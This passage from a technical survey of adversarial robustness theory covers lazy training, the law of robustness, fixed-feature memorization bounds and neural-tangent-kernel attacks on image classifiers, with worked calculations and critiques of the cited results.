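Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew like √d, so vulnerability rose with image size, though accuracy did not depend on it. PGD training weakened the dependence of vulnerability on size and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Vulnerability depended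 on resolution in much the same way for a 12-class set of ImageNet photographs, which they shrank instead of enlarging.

As with the enlarged MNIST digits described earlier, the data cannot explain the extra fragility on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images. A linear classifier shows how the random starting weights could explain it. If each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical copies, the training images do not vary in three quarters of the input directions. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, so the starting weights in the other directions remain. These weights cancel within each block of a clean image and have no effect, but an attacker can change the copies separately. Adversarial training also changes the copies separately, so it can remove these weights. This fits the results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, although convolutional networks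 do not necessarily behave like linear classifiers.

They also found that gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images as training went on, and that the gap between the two norms grew like √d. They suggest that networks tend to revert to their starting gradients away from the training points.

### A theorem for lazily trained networks

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) extend the argument to trained networks in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. They use the two-layer ReLU network above and train only the hidden weights. They call a network lazy if every w_s is within C₀/√m of its starting value, for some constant C₀.

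Their theorem takes any fixed input x with ‖x‖ = 1. With probability at least 1 − γ over the starting weights, a step along the gradient, of length of order 1/√d, flips the sign of the output for every lazy network at once. The width has to satisfy

max{d^2.4, C₃ log(1/γ)} ≤ m ≤ C₄ exp(d^0.24)

where C₃ and C₄ do not depend on m or d. Because the result covers every lazy network at once, it makes no difference which data, labels or algorithm produced the weights. Even adversarial training cannot help while the weights stay this close to their start.

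The proof needs three bounds, each of which must hold for all lazy networks:

- **The output is at most 2√(log(2/γ)) + C₀.** The starting output is of order 1. Training changes each neuron's output by at most C₀/√m, and adding m such changes and dividing by √m gives at most C₀.
- **The gradient has length at least √d/4.** It starts at about √(d/2). Moving the weights changes it directly by at most C₀. It can also change because neurons switch on or off, but only neurons with |w_s·x| ≤ C₀/√m at the start can do so. There are on the order of √m of them, too few to cancel much of the gradient.
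- **The gradient changes by only a small fraction of √d during the step.** This bound requires both limits on the width.

Suppose f(x) is positive. Let G be the length of the gradient, D the largest change in the gradient along the way, and r the length of the step. Then

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) − r(G − D)

The sign flips once r exceeds f(x)/(G − D). Since f(x) is of order 1 and G − D is of order √d, a step of order 1/√d is enough.

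The theorem is about one fixed input, but it implies a bound on robust error. Averaged over starting weights, the share of inputs on which the attack fails for at least one lazy network is at most γ. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this share exceeds 10% is at most 10γ. So for any distribution of unit-length inputs, with probability at least 1 − 10γ, every lazy network has a robust error of at least 0.9. This holds for any labels, because if an attacker can flip a prediction, either the original prediction or the new one is wrong.

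### How restrictive is the width condition?

The two limits on the width are compatible only if d^2.4 is at most C₄ exp(d^0.24). With the constants set to 1, this fails for every realistic input size:

| Input | d | Lower limit on m | Upper limit on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 8.8 million | 141 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 2.7 trillion | 39 million |
| Smallest d with an allowed width | about 3 million | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

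C₄ would have to exceed 60,000 to allow any width for MNIST. In the proof, when C₀ = 1, the bound on the change in the gradient also includes the term 327·d^0.25, which is smaller than the guaranteed gradient, √d/4, only when d is above about 3 trillion.

The theorem still holds in the limit of large d, but it does not cover networks trained on existing image datasets. A network that fails the condition is not necessarily robust. The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary, since only the third bound needs it. An estimated 1.1% of neurons switch at d = 784, which suggests that the gradient is fairly stable at ordinary sizes too.

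The bound on the output also depends on the constant C₀, so the required perturbation is of order (1 + C₀)/√d. With C₀ = 10 and d = 784, the output could reach about 10 while the starting gradient is about 20. The bounds therefore do not rule out a network that withstands perturbations half as long as the input.

### What the MNIST experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested their prediction on MNIST images of 0s and 1s, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. They trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden neurons and stopped training if any neuron's weights moved further than C₀/√m from their starting values, where m is the number of hidden neurons and C₀ was between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%. The shortest step along the gradient that flipped a prediction, as a share of the input's length, shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels.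 This step was longer when C₀ was larger.

They also ran adversarial training, moving the weights back within the allowed distance after each update. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack fell sharply at a perturbation length of about 5/√d and reached zero just above that. This matches the predicted scaling, but for 784-pixel inputs, 5/√d is 18% of the input's length, five times the 3.6% for a typical random network.

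In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed the perturbation length at 0.2 and varied how far the neurons could move from their starting weights. Networks confined to a small distance had zero accuracy under attack. When neurons could move slightly further than 25/√m, training produced networks that withstood the attack completely. They suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime.

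The experiment also allows a simpler explanation, which is that training makes the learned outputs large enough to outweigh the starting function without changing the features much. At d = 784, a perturbation of length 0.2 changes the starting function by about 4, while moving every neuron by 25/√m can change the output by up to 25. At m = 100,000, a move of that size can switch at most about 6% of the neurons on a given input.

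The fragility that the theorem describes comes from the starting function, since nearly all of the gradient in the second bound is there before training. The theorem therefore doesn't cover models that start from zero output, including NTK models that theorists have proved robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that their result may also cast doubt on an assumption in Gao and colleagues' (2019) convergence proof for adversarial training, but only if the differences between the two settings don't matter.

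### A quadratic target and unlimited data

Dohmatob and Bietti study a problem with no noise and no shortage of data. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the target is

f*(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B)

where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The learner sees unlimited examples, and the input dimension d and the width m grow at a fixed ratio. Any fragility must come from the target, the architecture, the training method or the starting weights.

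Alongside their normalized gradient energy (the model's Dirichlet energy divided by the target's), they report the test error divided by that of a model that always outputs zero. They compare four regimes:

- In the fully trained network, f(x) = Σ_j (x·w_j)² + s, stochastic gradient descent learns the hidden weights. It finds the best approximation to B of rank m.
- In the random features model, the hidden weights are Gaussian with covariance Γ, and training sets only the output weights. The alignment α = tr(BΓ)/(‖B‖‖Γ‖), with ‖·‖ the root of the sum of squared entries, measures how well the random draw suits the target.
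- The neural tangent model uses the tangent features of the hidden layer and leaves out the starting function.
- The lazy models keep the starting function and train either the output layer or a linearized hidden layer.

The results below are for the regimes without a starting function. S is the sum of the squares of the m largest eigenvalues of B, divided by the sum of the squares of all its eigenvalues.

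| Model | Test error | Gradient energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 − S | S |
| Random features, m much larger than d | 1 − α² | α² |
| Neural tangent, B proportional to the identity, m ≤ d | 1 − m/d | m/d |
| Always zero | 1 | 0 |

The two numbers in each row add up to 1 because of Pythagoras' theorem, although Dohmatob and Bietti describe the relationship as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A quadratic function xᵀMx − tr(M) has mean square 2‖M‖² and gradient energy 4‖M‖², so normalized gradient energy is another measure of how large a model's outputs are. The error of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with the fit, so the mean square of the target equals that of the model plus that of the error. Dividing by the mean square of the target gives the sum of 1. A model that has learned less of the target therefore has smaller gradients, and a model that always outputs zero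 is the most "robust".

Suppose B has only one nonzero eigenvalue and d = 784. The fully trained network learns the target perfectly and has gradient energy 1. A very wide random features model with Γ proportional to the identity has α² = 1/784, so its error is 0.999 and its gradient energy is 0.001. Judged by gradient energy, the random features model appears a thousand times more robust, but only because it has learned almost none of the target.

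Adversarial risk gives a more sensible ranking because it includes the ordinary error. If B is proportional to the identity and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε, the perfect model's adversarial risk is about 2ε² times the zero model's. The perfect model therefore has the lower adversarial risk until ε reaches about 0.7, which is 2.5% of a typical input's length at d = 784. For larger ε, there is a real trade-off if the labels stay fixed under attack, much as in linear regression.

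### What the starting function adds

A sum above 1 is more informative, because it means that a model has larger gradients than its accuracy accounts for. For example, an untrained network with the activation t² − 1 and normalized gradient energy r has test error 1 + r, so its sum is 1 + 2r. Fully training a network wide enough to learn the target moves its gradient energy from r to 1, which makes it more robust if it started steeper than the target and less robust if it started flatter.

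Dohmatob and Bietti state that the starting function in the lazy tangent model leaves the test error unchanged and adds its own gradient energy to the model's. They report simulations with d = 450 that are consistent with both claims. But the two claims cannot both hold for a model trained to its optimum. When m ≥ d, the optimal test error is zero, so the model equals the target and has the same gradient. More generally, the starting function with this activation is a combination of tangent features, so an optimal fit cancels it.

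Their result for lazy training of the output layer has no such problem. They use a ridge penalty on the change in the output weights to represent early stopping. With a positive penalty, part of the starting function remains and worsens both test error and gradient energy. This effect vanishes when training reaches the optimum.

When training data is scarce, part of the starting function can survive even if training runs to the end. For example, when a linear model with d = 784 is trained to fit random ±1 labels on 100 random unit-length inputs, gradient descent from zero finds weights of length about 11. Gradient descent from standard Gaussian weights fits the labels just as well, but it leaves a random component of length about 26 perpendicular to the training inputs, which brings the total length to about 28. An attack of the same size can then move the output more than twice as far.

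On new random inputs, the leftover component also adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.93, nearly as large as the labels, which lowers accuracy too. It harms robustness without harming accuracy only when clean inputs never vary in the directions that training did not change, as with the copied pixels. Starting from zero output avoids the problem in both cases.

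## Fitting noisy labels with fixed features

A model that starts from zero output can still become fragile if it fits random errors in its training labels. To fit an error, the output must move away from its usual value near one input. Doing this at many inputs while keeping the function smooth takes many parameters, and the law of robustness gives a lower bound on how many.

### One neuron per example

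In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured a trade-off between a network's size and its smoothness. For n random inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, with coin-flip labels of +1 or −1, they conjectured that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k).

Two simple constructions match this rate. If n is well below d, a single linear neuron with weights Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y fits every label, and its weight vector has length at most √(2n) with high probability. If k = n, each example can have its own neuron:

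f(x) = Σ_i 10·y_i·ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9)

Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each neuron is active only near its own example and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 10. Fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about n/d neurons, but the conjecture predicts that a network of that size has a Lipschitz constant of order √d. Smooth fitting therefore takes about d times as many neurons.

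Bubeck and colleagues proved a weaker bound of order √(d/k) for n ≥ d. A network with k neurons depends on its input only through k projections. Two inputs with opposite labels are about √2 apart, but their projections onto k typical directions are only about √(2k/d) apart, and the output must change by 2 over that distance. With at least d examples, no choice of k directions separates all the pairs unusually well.

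In ReLU networks trained on n = 10,000 randomly labeled examples in d = 10 to 5,000 dimensions, the largest gradient across 1,000 random inputs stayed roughly constant as d increased when there was one neuron per example. With 10n/d neurons, it grew in proportion to √d.

### The universal law

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any kind of model. Labels lie between −1 and 1, and the noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, so no function of the input can have a smaller expected squared error. If a model with p parameters has a training error of at most σ² − Δ, then with high probability

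Lip(f) ≥ c·(Δ/σ)·√(nd/p)

where c hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for all settings of the parameters at once. A two-layer network has about kd parameters, which gives √(n/k) again.

The proof uses a property of the inputs called isoperimetry. It requires every function with Lipschitz constant L to stay close to its mean:

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

To fit coin-flip labels, a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen independently of the data, must equal +1 on about half of the d-dimensional inputs and −1 on the rest. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of these values, so a random input produces that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. The probability that the function fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). With M candidate functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most M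 times this bound. For a fine grid over p bounded parameters, log M is about p, up to a logarithmic factor. A fit is therefore unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

The same argument covers partial fits. Each label is its mean given the input plus noise z_i. Expanding the squared error shows that if the training error is σ² − Δ, the average of f(x_i)z_i is at least Δ/4, so the function must correlate with the noise. Isoperimetry makes this unlikely for any single smooth function.

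The theorem requires noise because otherwise a small class could contain a smooth function that is correct everywhere. It also requires bounded weights. Bubeck and Sellke show why by constructing a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that can take extremely large values. Each large value selects a different function, and one of these functions fits at least three quarters of the random labels with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2), even when n is exponential in d.

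Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian inputs and for uniform inputs on a sphere or cube, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. If photographs came from one isoperimetric distribution and had length 1, differences in overall brightness could shift them by only about 1/√d, but real photographs vary far more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption but obtains weaker bounds. For bounded weights, the bound is of order √(n/p), without the factor of d. For arbitrary functions, it is of order n^(1/d), which for MNIST is 60,000^(1/784), or about 1.01.

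### What the law predicts for MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the noise factor, the law gives:

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1 |

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on adversarially trained MNIST networks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million, far fewer than the 47 million the law requires when the dimension is the number of pixels. They suggest using an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead, which lowers the requirement to roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. A similar estimate for ImageNet gives 10 to 100 billion. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured test accuracy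 under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law relates training error to an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

Label noise could close the gap just as well. Since Δ is at most σ², the factor Δ/σ is at most σ. If 1% of ±1 labels are wrong at random, σ is about 0.2. With d still at 784, the number of parameters needed for a Lipschitz constant of 1 then falls from 47 million to about 1.9 million.

The constants matter even more. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026, preprint) proves the law with explicit constants and obtains a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of at most (Δ/512)·√(nd/p) for Gaussian inputs. If the MNIST labels were pure noise, so that Δ could be as large as 1, this bound would exceed 1 only for models with fewer than about 180 parameters. Any function that takes the values +1 and −1 on inputs of length 1 already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The law therefore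 describes how the required number of parameters scales with n and d, but it does not establish 47 million as a threshold for MNIST.

### A necessary condition

Some models with nd parameters can fit the labels smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump of height y_i at each training input, which takes n(d + 1) parameters and gives a bounded Lipschitz constant when the inputs are well separated. But their law of robustness is only a lower bound, so it does not imply that a particular model with nd parameters can fit the labels smoothly, or that training would find such a fit.

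A smooth function can also fit the training labels without learning to predict new ones. The bump function is zero away from the training inputs, and under isoperimetry every smooth function behaves similarly. With inputs of length 1, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically differs from its mean by about L/√d at a new input. For L = 1 and d = 784 that is 0.036, so the function takes nearly the same value on almost all new inputs and reaches ±1 only near training examples. Smooth functions can separate classes only if the data are a mixture, for instance with one component for each class. On data from a single isoperimetric distribution, the law describes what is needed to memorize labels smoothly.

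The law applies only to models that memorize noise, meaning their training error is below the noise level. It doesn't restrict a model that stops training before that point. Distilling a large network into a small one does not help, because the law still applies to the small network.

### Memorization with fixed features

A function with a large Lipschitz constant may be steep only where inputs almost never fall. Bubeck and Sellke note that some functions fit random labels with an exponentially small mean squared gradient, so no universal law can hold for average gradients.

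With fixed features, it can. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, measures robustness by the square root of the Dirichlet energy, counting only gradients along the sphere that contains the inputs. For several fixed-feature models, this quantity is at least

(σ² − training error)·√n′

up to logarithmic factors, where n′ depends on the model:

| Model | n′ |
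|---|---|
| Linear regression | n |
| Infinitely wide random features or NTK, with d > n | n |
| Random features, with k proportional to d | n |
| NTK, with k proportional to d | n/k |

The bound covers ridge regression as well as exact fits, and minimum-norm interpolation attains it for suitable activations, including ReLU.

Linear regression has exactly d parameters, so √(nd/p) equals √n and extra dimensions do not help. This agrees with the earlier example of 100 random labels in 784 dimensions, where the fitted weights had length 11. More surprisingly, infinitely wide models have typical gradients as large as a linear model's for many activations, even though they have unlimited parameters and the universal law therefore gives no useful bound.

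### Why more random features do not help

Bombari and colleagues prove a similar result for finite random features models with far more than nd parameters. They assume that inputs have mean zero and length √d and satisfy isoperimetry. Each label is the value of a target function plus independent noise with variance σ². The model outputs zero at the start of training.

The input gradient at a new point z is A(z)Y, where

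A(z) = J(z)ᵀΦᵀK⁻¹

Column i of this d × n matrix is the contribution of label i to the gradient. The proof bounds the size of the matrix in three steps.

The noise in the labels adds a random vector to the gradient, with mean squared length σ²‖A(z)‖_F², where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries. The rest of the labels is independent of the noise, so its contribution to the gradient is unlikely to cancel this vector. The sensitivity is therefore at least (σ/2)·‖z‖·‖A(z)‖_F with high probability.

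Bombari and colleagues subtract each feature's mean, which would otherwise dominate the calculation, and write Φ̃ for the centred training features. They call J(z)ᵀΦ̃ᵀ the interaction matrix, which measures how strongly the change in the features at z overlaps with the training features. Up to a correction of order √(n + d)/d, ‖A(z)‖_F is at least the size of the interaction matrix divided by the largest eigenvalue of the centred kernel matrix. When n is at least d, that eigenvalue is at most of order kn/d.

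It remains to calculate the size of the interaction matrix, which is close to

(E ψ′(g))²·k·√(n/d)

where ψ is the activation and g is a standard normal variable. Combining these results with ‖z‖ = √d gives a sensitivity of at least order

√d · (d/(kn)) · k√(n/d) = d/√n

The width k cancels because adding neurons enlarges the interaction matrix and the kernel in the same proportion. The theorem assumes that n·log³n grows more slowly than d^(3/2), which makes d/√n larger than n^(1/6). The sensitivity therefore grows at least as fast as n^(1/6) at any width that is much larger than both n and d but not exponentially large.

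Full MNIST does not satisfy the condition on n, since 784^(3/2) is about 22,000 and n is 60,000. With all constants set to 1, the main term d/√n is 3.2 and the correction, multiplied by ‖z‖, is 8.8, so the lower bound is vacuous. CIFAR-10 is more favorable, with 50,000 images and d^(3/2) of about 170,000, but the factor log³n is above 1,000 for both datasets. The condition is asymptotic, so a single dataset cannot settle whether it holds, but the proof gives no guarantee at these sizes.

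The bound n^(1/6) is also small compared with the sensitivity of an ordinary accurate model. On a sphere, any function whose output varies by order 1 across new inputs, including the true target, has a root-mean-square sensitivity of at least about √d. The theorem isolates the sensitivity that comes from fitting noise, which is present even if the model has learned nothing.

### The role of the activation

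The theorem requires E ψ′(g) to be nonzero, so the activation must have a linear component. We can see why this matters in a simple case with very many random features, n much smaller than d, and balanced random labels on inputs of length 1. The kernel matrix is then close to a multiple of the identity, apart from a constant term that the balanced labels cancel, so each training example contributes almost independently.

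For ψ = tanh, the kernel is nearly linear in x·x_i when the two inputs are almost perpendicular, so the model behaves much like linear regression. Its gradient at a new input is about 0.93·Σ_i y_i x_i, which has length 0.93√n. For ψ(t) = t², the fitted function is approximately Σ_i y_i(x·x_i)², and its gradient is 2Σ_i y_i(x·x_i)x_i. Since x·x_i is only about 1/√d at a new input, the length of this gradient is about 2√(n/d). With n = 100 and d = 10,000, the sensitivity is 9.3 for tanh and 0.2 for t².

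Bombari and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. They fitted random features models to between 400 and 1,600 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of features grew, sensitivity levelled off for the tanh activation but kept falling for t². The choice of activation had a similar effect on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the pattern extends beyond Gaussian inputs.

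### When tangent features reach the law's rate

The same paper finds a model that does become robust. The model is a two-layer network with 2k hidden neurons, paired as described earlier so that the initial output is zero. Training adjusts only the linearized hidden weights, which gives p = 2kd parameters. The activation ψ must be even, meaning ψ(−t) = ψ(t).

The sensitivity is then at most of order

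log k · (1 + √(n/k)) · √(n/k)

Once k is at least n, this becomes log k·√(nd/p), which matches the universal lower bound up to the logarithm, so the model is robust when p exceeds nd by a logarithmic factor. The proof multiplies bounds on the interaction matrix, the inverse kernel and the labels. The even activation keeps the interaction matrix small by removing the linear component, as t² does in the simple case. In the experiments, the tangent model's sensitivity with tanh levelled off at about ten times its value with t².

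The theorem assumes that k is at most of order d, which Bombari and colleagues describe as a technical requirement. Robustness requires k to be at least n, so the theorem establishes robustness only when n is at most of order d. MNIST has 77 times as many training images as pixels per image, so the theorem does not show that a tangent model with 47 million parameters would be robust on it.

The other restriction is that the theorem does not establish that the tangent model is an accurate and robust classifier, only that it memorizes its labels smoothly. With an even activation, the model gives x and −x the same output, so it cannot represent a linear classifier. Its bounded sensitivity also makes its output nearly constant on new inputs, because the inputs come from a single isoperimetric distribution.

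### Why this does not contradict the lazy-training theorem

Wang and colleagues proved that every lazily trained network in their setting is fragile, but the tangent model of Bombari and colleagues, which approximates a lazily trained network, can be robust. The main difference is the starting function. In the networks of Wang and colleagues, it has a large gradient that remains after lazy training. In the paired network, its gradient is zero, so the only gradient comes from fitting the labels. As width grows, the gradient from fitting shrinks in proportion to √(n/k), while the gradient of a random starting function stays the same size.

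The two theorems also cover different networks. Wang and colleagues use ReLU, which is not an even function, and need a width of at least d^2.4, whereas Bombari and colleagues allow a width of at most order d. Starting from zero output is not enough for robustness either, since the random features models with tanh start from zero output and stay sensitive at any width.

### Preprints from 2026

The universal law assumes bounded weights, so it left part of the original conjecture open. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) had also settled the two-layer case under that assumption. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026 preprint) removes this assumption for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. Its lower bound is of order √(n/k), up to one logarithmic factor.

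Shmalo's proof puts a grid over the functions a network can compute instead of over its weights. A ReLU neuron creates a kink along a hyperplane, where the slope of the output jumps. After neurons with the same hyperplane are merged, almost every point on a kink belongs to only one neuron, so no other neuron can cancel the jump. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a jump larger than 2L, which bounds the size of each merged neuron however large the original weights were. The argument fails for smooth activations because two neurons with very large opposite weights can combine without leaving a kink.

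The bound holds for any hidden weights, including learned ones. Shmalo also shows how to construct a ReLU network with 2n neurons and a Lipschitz constant below 5 that fits any given labels on well-separated inputs. It remains open whether two-layer ReLU networks with far fewer than n neurons can reach the predicted rate.

Peter instead relaxes the assumptions on the data. The rate √(nd/p) still holds when the inputs form a stationary Markov chain, so that successive inputs depend on one another, and when they concentrate less tightly than isoperimetry requires, provided p is not too large compared with n.

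More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, another preprint, connect the law to robust generalization, that is, whether low error under attack on the training set carries over to new inputs. If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε and a function with Lipschitz constant L has training error T, its training error under attack is at most (√T + Lε)². Its expected test error under attack is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise. The gap between the two is therefore at least

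σ² − (√T + Lε)²

For an exact fit with σ² = 0.25, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. A smooth function can therefore be robust to attacks at its training examples and still predict poorly on new inputs.

More and colleagues then use this gap to derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu, Huang and Zhang found without an attack. For functions with small loss under attack, they derive a bound that also depends on the attacker's budget. But the link to adversarial robustness is limited, because the gap in the example would be at least 0.25 even with ε = 0. Under the formula, all of the gap comes from fitting noisy labels and none from the attack.

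## Adversarial examples computed from the neural tangent kernel

The theorems on fixed features bound the size of the input gradient. For a very wide network whose output starts at zero, the gradient itself has a formula, so an attacker can calculate adversarial examples before anyone trains the network. Tsilivis and Kempe derived this attack and tested it on finite networks. They also used the formula to split a network's prediction into features, some much more robust than others.

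### An attack that does not need the weights

With zero starting output, the closed-form NTK prediction given earlier is a weighted sum of kernel values, f_t(x) = Σ_i u_i Θ(x, x_i), with these coefficients after training time t:

u = Θ⁻¹(I − e^(−ηΘt))Y

The coefficients do not depend on x, so the input gradient is

∇f_t(x) = Σ_i u_i ∇_xΘ(x, x_i)

Tsilivis and Kempe turn the output into a probability with a sigmoid function and attack the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss is ∇f_t(x) times a number whose sign is always opposite to the label y. The fast gradient sign attack is therefore

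δ = −yε·sign(∇f_t(x))

An attacker needs to know the architecture, the training images with their labels, and the training time, but does not need to know the weights, query the network, or train a substitute. However, knowing the exact training set is a strong requirement, and the attacker has to solve a linear system with one equation per training example.

### Transfer to wide networks

To test the attack, Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden neurons and frozen output weights. The kernel of this architecture is

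Θ(x, x′) = (½ − θ/2π)(x·x′)

where θ is the angle between the inputs. The factor in brackets is the probability that a random neuron is on for both of them. The networks learned either all ten MNIST digits or to tell cars from planes in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training used the squared error and a small learning rate, and ran for 100,000 passes through the data, with three random starts for each dataset.

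The loss gradients of the networks and the kernel pointed in nearly the same direction throughout training. Attacks computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as fast as attacks computed from the networks' own weights, and both eventually reduced it to 0%. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Ordinary MNIST classifiers do badly under almost any gradient attack at a budget of 0.3, so the agreement between the gradients is better evidence for the theory than the drop to 0% accuracy.

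Networks with different random initializations also had nearly identical gradients, all close to the kernel's. This explains why adversarial examples transfer between wide networks with the same architecture and training data, since the kernel determines how each one fits the labels. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the explanation may extend to fully connected networks of different depths, because the kernel for each depth is a simple function of the kernel for the depth below.

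The comparison leaves out the starting function, which Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted from each network's output because the formula does not include it. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knows the starting weights could move the starting function by about 0.5 with a budget of 8/255. The kernel attack typically moves it by only about 0.01, because the attack's signs do not depend on those weights. The full network can therefore be more vulnerable than the kernel predicts, even when the kernel attack works.

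These experiments cover only two-layer networks in the lazy regime. An attack on training data that Yuan and Wu introduced in 2021 provides some evidence of transfer to deeper networks. It uses the NTK formula to find small changes to the training images that make a model trained on them generalize poorly. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reports that a pretrained ResNet-50 reached only 55.3% test accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 images altered this way. However, the survey also notes that the alterations are linearly separable by class. A network could therefore learn the alterations instead of the images, and the attack could succeed even if the NTK described that network poorly.

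### Features from the eigenvectors

The kernel matrix has eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular unit eigenvectors v_i, each with one entry per training example. Writing Θ⁻¹ in terms of them splits the fully trained prediction into a sum of n functions, where n is the number of training examples:

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λ_i)·(Θ(x, X)·v_i)·(v_i·Y)

Tsilivis and Kempe call each of these functions a feature. On the training set, f⁽ⁱ⁾ equals the projection of the labels onto v_i. The input gradient of the whole prediction is the sum of the features' gradients, so each feature contributes to an adversarial perturbation.

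Two training points are enough to show why small eigenvalues matter. Take two inputs of length 1, and scale the kernel so that each has similarity 1 with itself and c = 0.99 with the other. The eigenvalues are 1 + c = 1.99, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and 1 − c = 0.01, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. If the labels are +1 and −1, they lie entirely along the eigenvector with the small eigenvalue, and the prediction is

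f(x) = (Θ(x, x₁) − Θ(x, x₂))/(1 − c)

Dividing by 0.01 multiplies the kernel difference and its gradient by 100. The slope itself is less than 100, because the two kernel gradients are similar and partly cancel:

| Labels | Eigenvalue used | Slope, linear kernel | Slope between the points, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite | 0.01 | 14 | 67 |

Two points with a similarity of 0.99 under the linear kernel are 0.141 apart, and the output has to change by 2 over that distance. Similarity falls off faster with distance under the ReLU kernel, so two points with the same similarity are only 0.03 apart.

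Some steepness is unavoidable when two similar inputs have different labels, but the kernel determines how far the steepness extends. With the linear kernel, the slope is 14 at every input, including inputs unrelated to the pair. With the ReLU kernel, the slope drops from 67 to about 3 just outside the pair.

For a linear kernel with any number of points, feature i has slope |v_i·Y|/√λ_i, and its root-mean-square output on the training set is |v_i·Y|/√n. Dividing the output by the slope gives the typical distance from a training input to the feature's decision boundary:

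√(λ_i/n)

This distance is also the spread of the data along the i-th principal direction. With 10,000 examples, the typical distance to the boundary is 1 for a feature with eigenvalue 10,000 and 0.01 for one with eigenvalue 1. Features with large eigenvalues are therefore harder to reverse, but they don't necessarily predict the label. The formula is exact only for linear kernels.

### Which features are robust?

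Tsilivis and Kempe measured the usefulness and robustness of the first 100 features of several fully connected and convolutional kernels. They defined usefulness as a feature's accuracy on held-out images when used alone as a classifier, and robustness as its accuracy after an FGSM attack on that same feature. Since FGSM takes only one step and these features are nonlinear, a stronger attack could lower some of the robustness scores.

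Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and looked similar across architectures. In the car-and-plane task, the fourth feature seemed to respond to an image's dominant colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. Many other features predicted the label but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack, and their gradients looked like noise. Ordinary kernel predictors therefore use both robust features and useful non-robust ones.

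Training also fits these features first. In the two-point example, it fits the equal-label direction 199 times as fast as the opposite-label one. Tsilivis and Kempe use this to explain why networks gain accuracy but lose robustness as ordinary training continues, because they learn the useful non-robust features after the robust ones.

Stopping training early should then help, because it leaves the features with small eigenvalues only partly learned. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove that in regression, NTK networks with early stopping achieve the best possible rate of adversarial error for target functions of a given smoothness. The minimum-norm exact fit, however, is vulnerable.

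### Keeping only the robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether deleting the fragile features would work as a defence. They ranked the features by measured robustness and built predictors from the top r, for increasing r. They attacked each predictor with perturbations computed from the full kernel and with others computed from the reduced predictor itself. On cars and planes, the reduced predictors gained some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate r. On the ten MNIST digits, no r gave both useful accuracy and robustness. They conclude that robust classification probably needs something like adversarial training, at least for the models they studied. They also measured how the kernel changes during adversarial training, when the features are no longer fixed.

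Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, apply the same idea to trained networks. They take the outputs of the last hidden layer, find the principal directions of those outputs on the training set, and keep only the directions with the highest scores for each class. This changes only the final layer's weights, so predictions take no longer to compute. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after the change:

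| Training | Clean images | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% → 88.5% | 1.0% → 4.4% | 0.4% → 9.7% |
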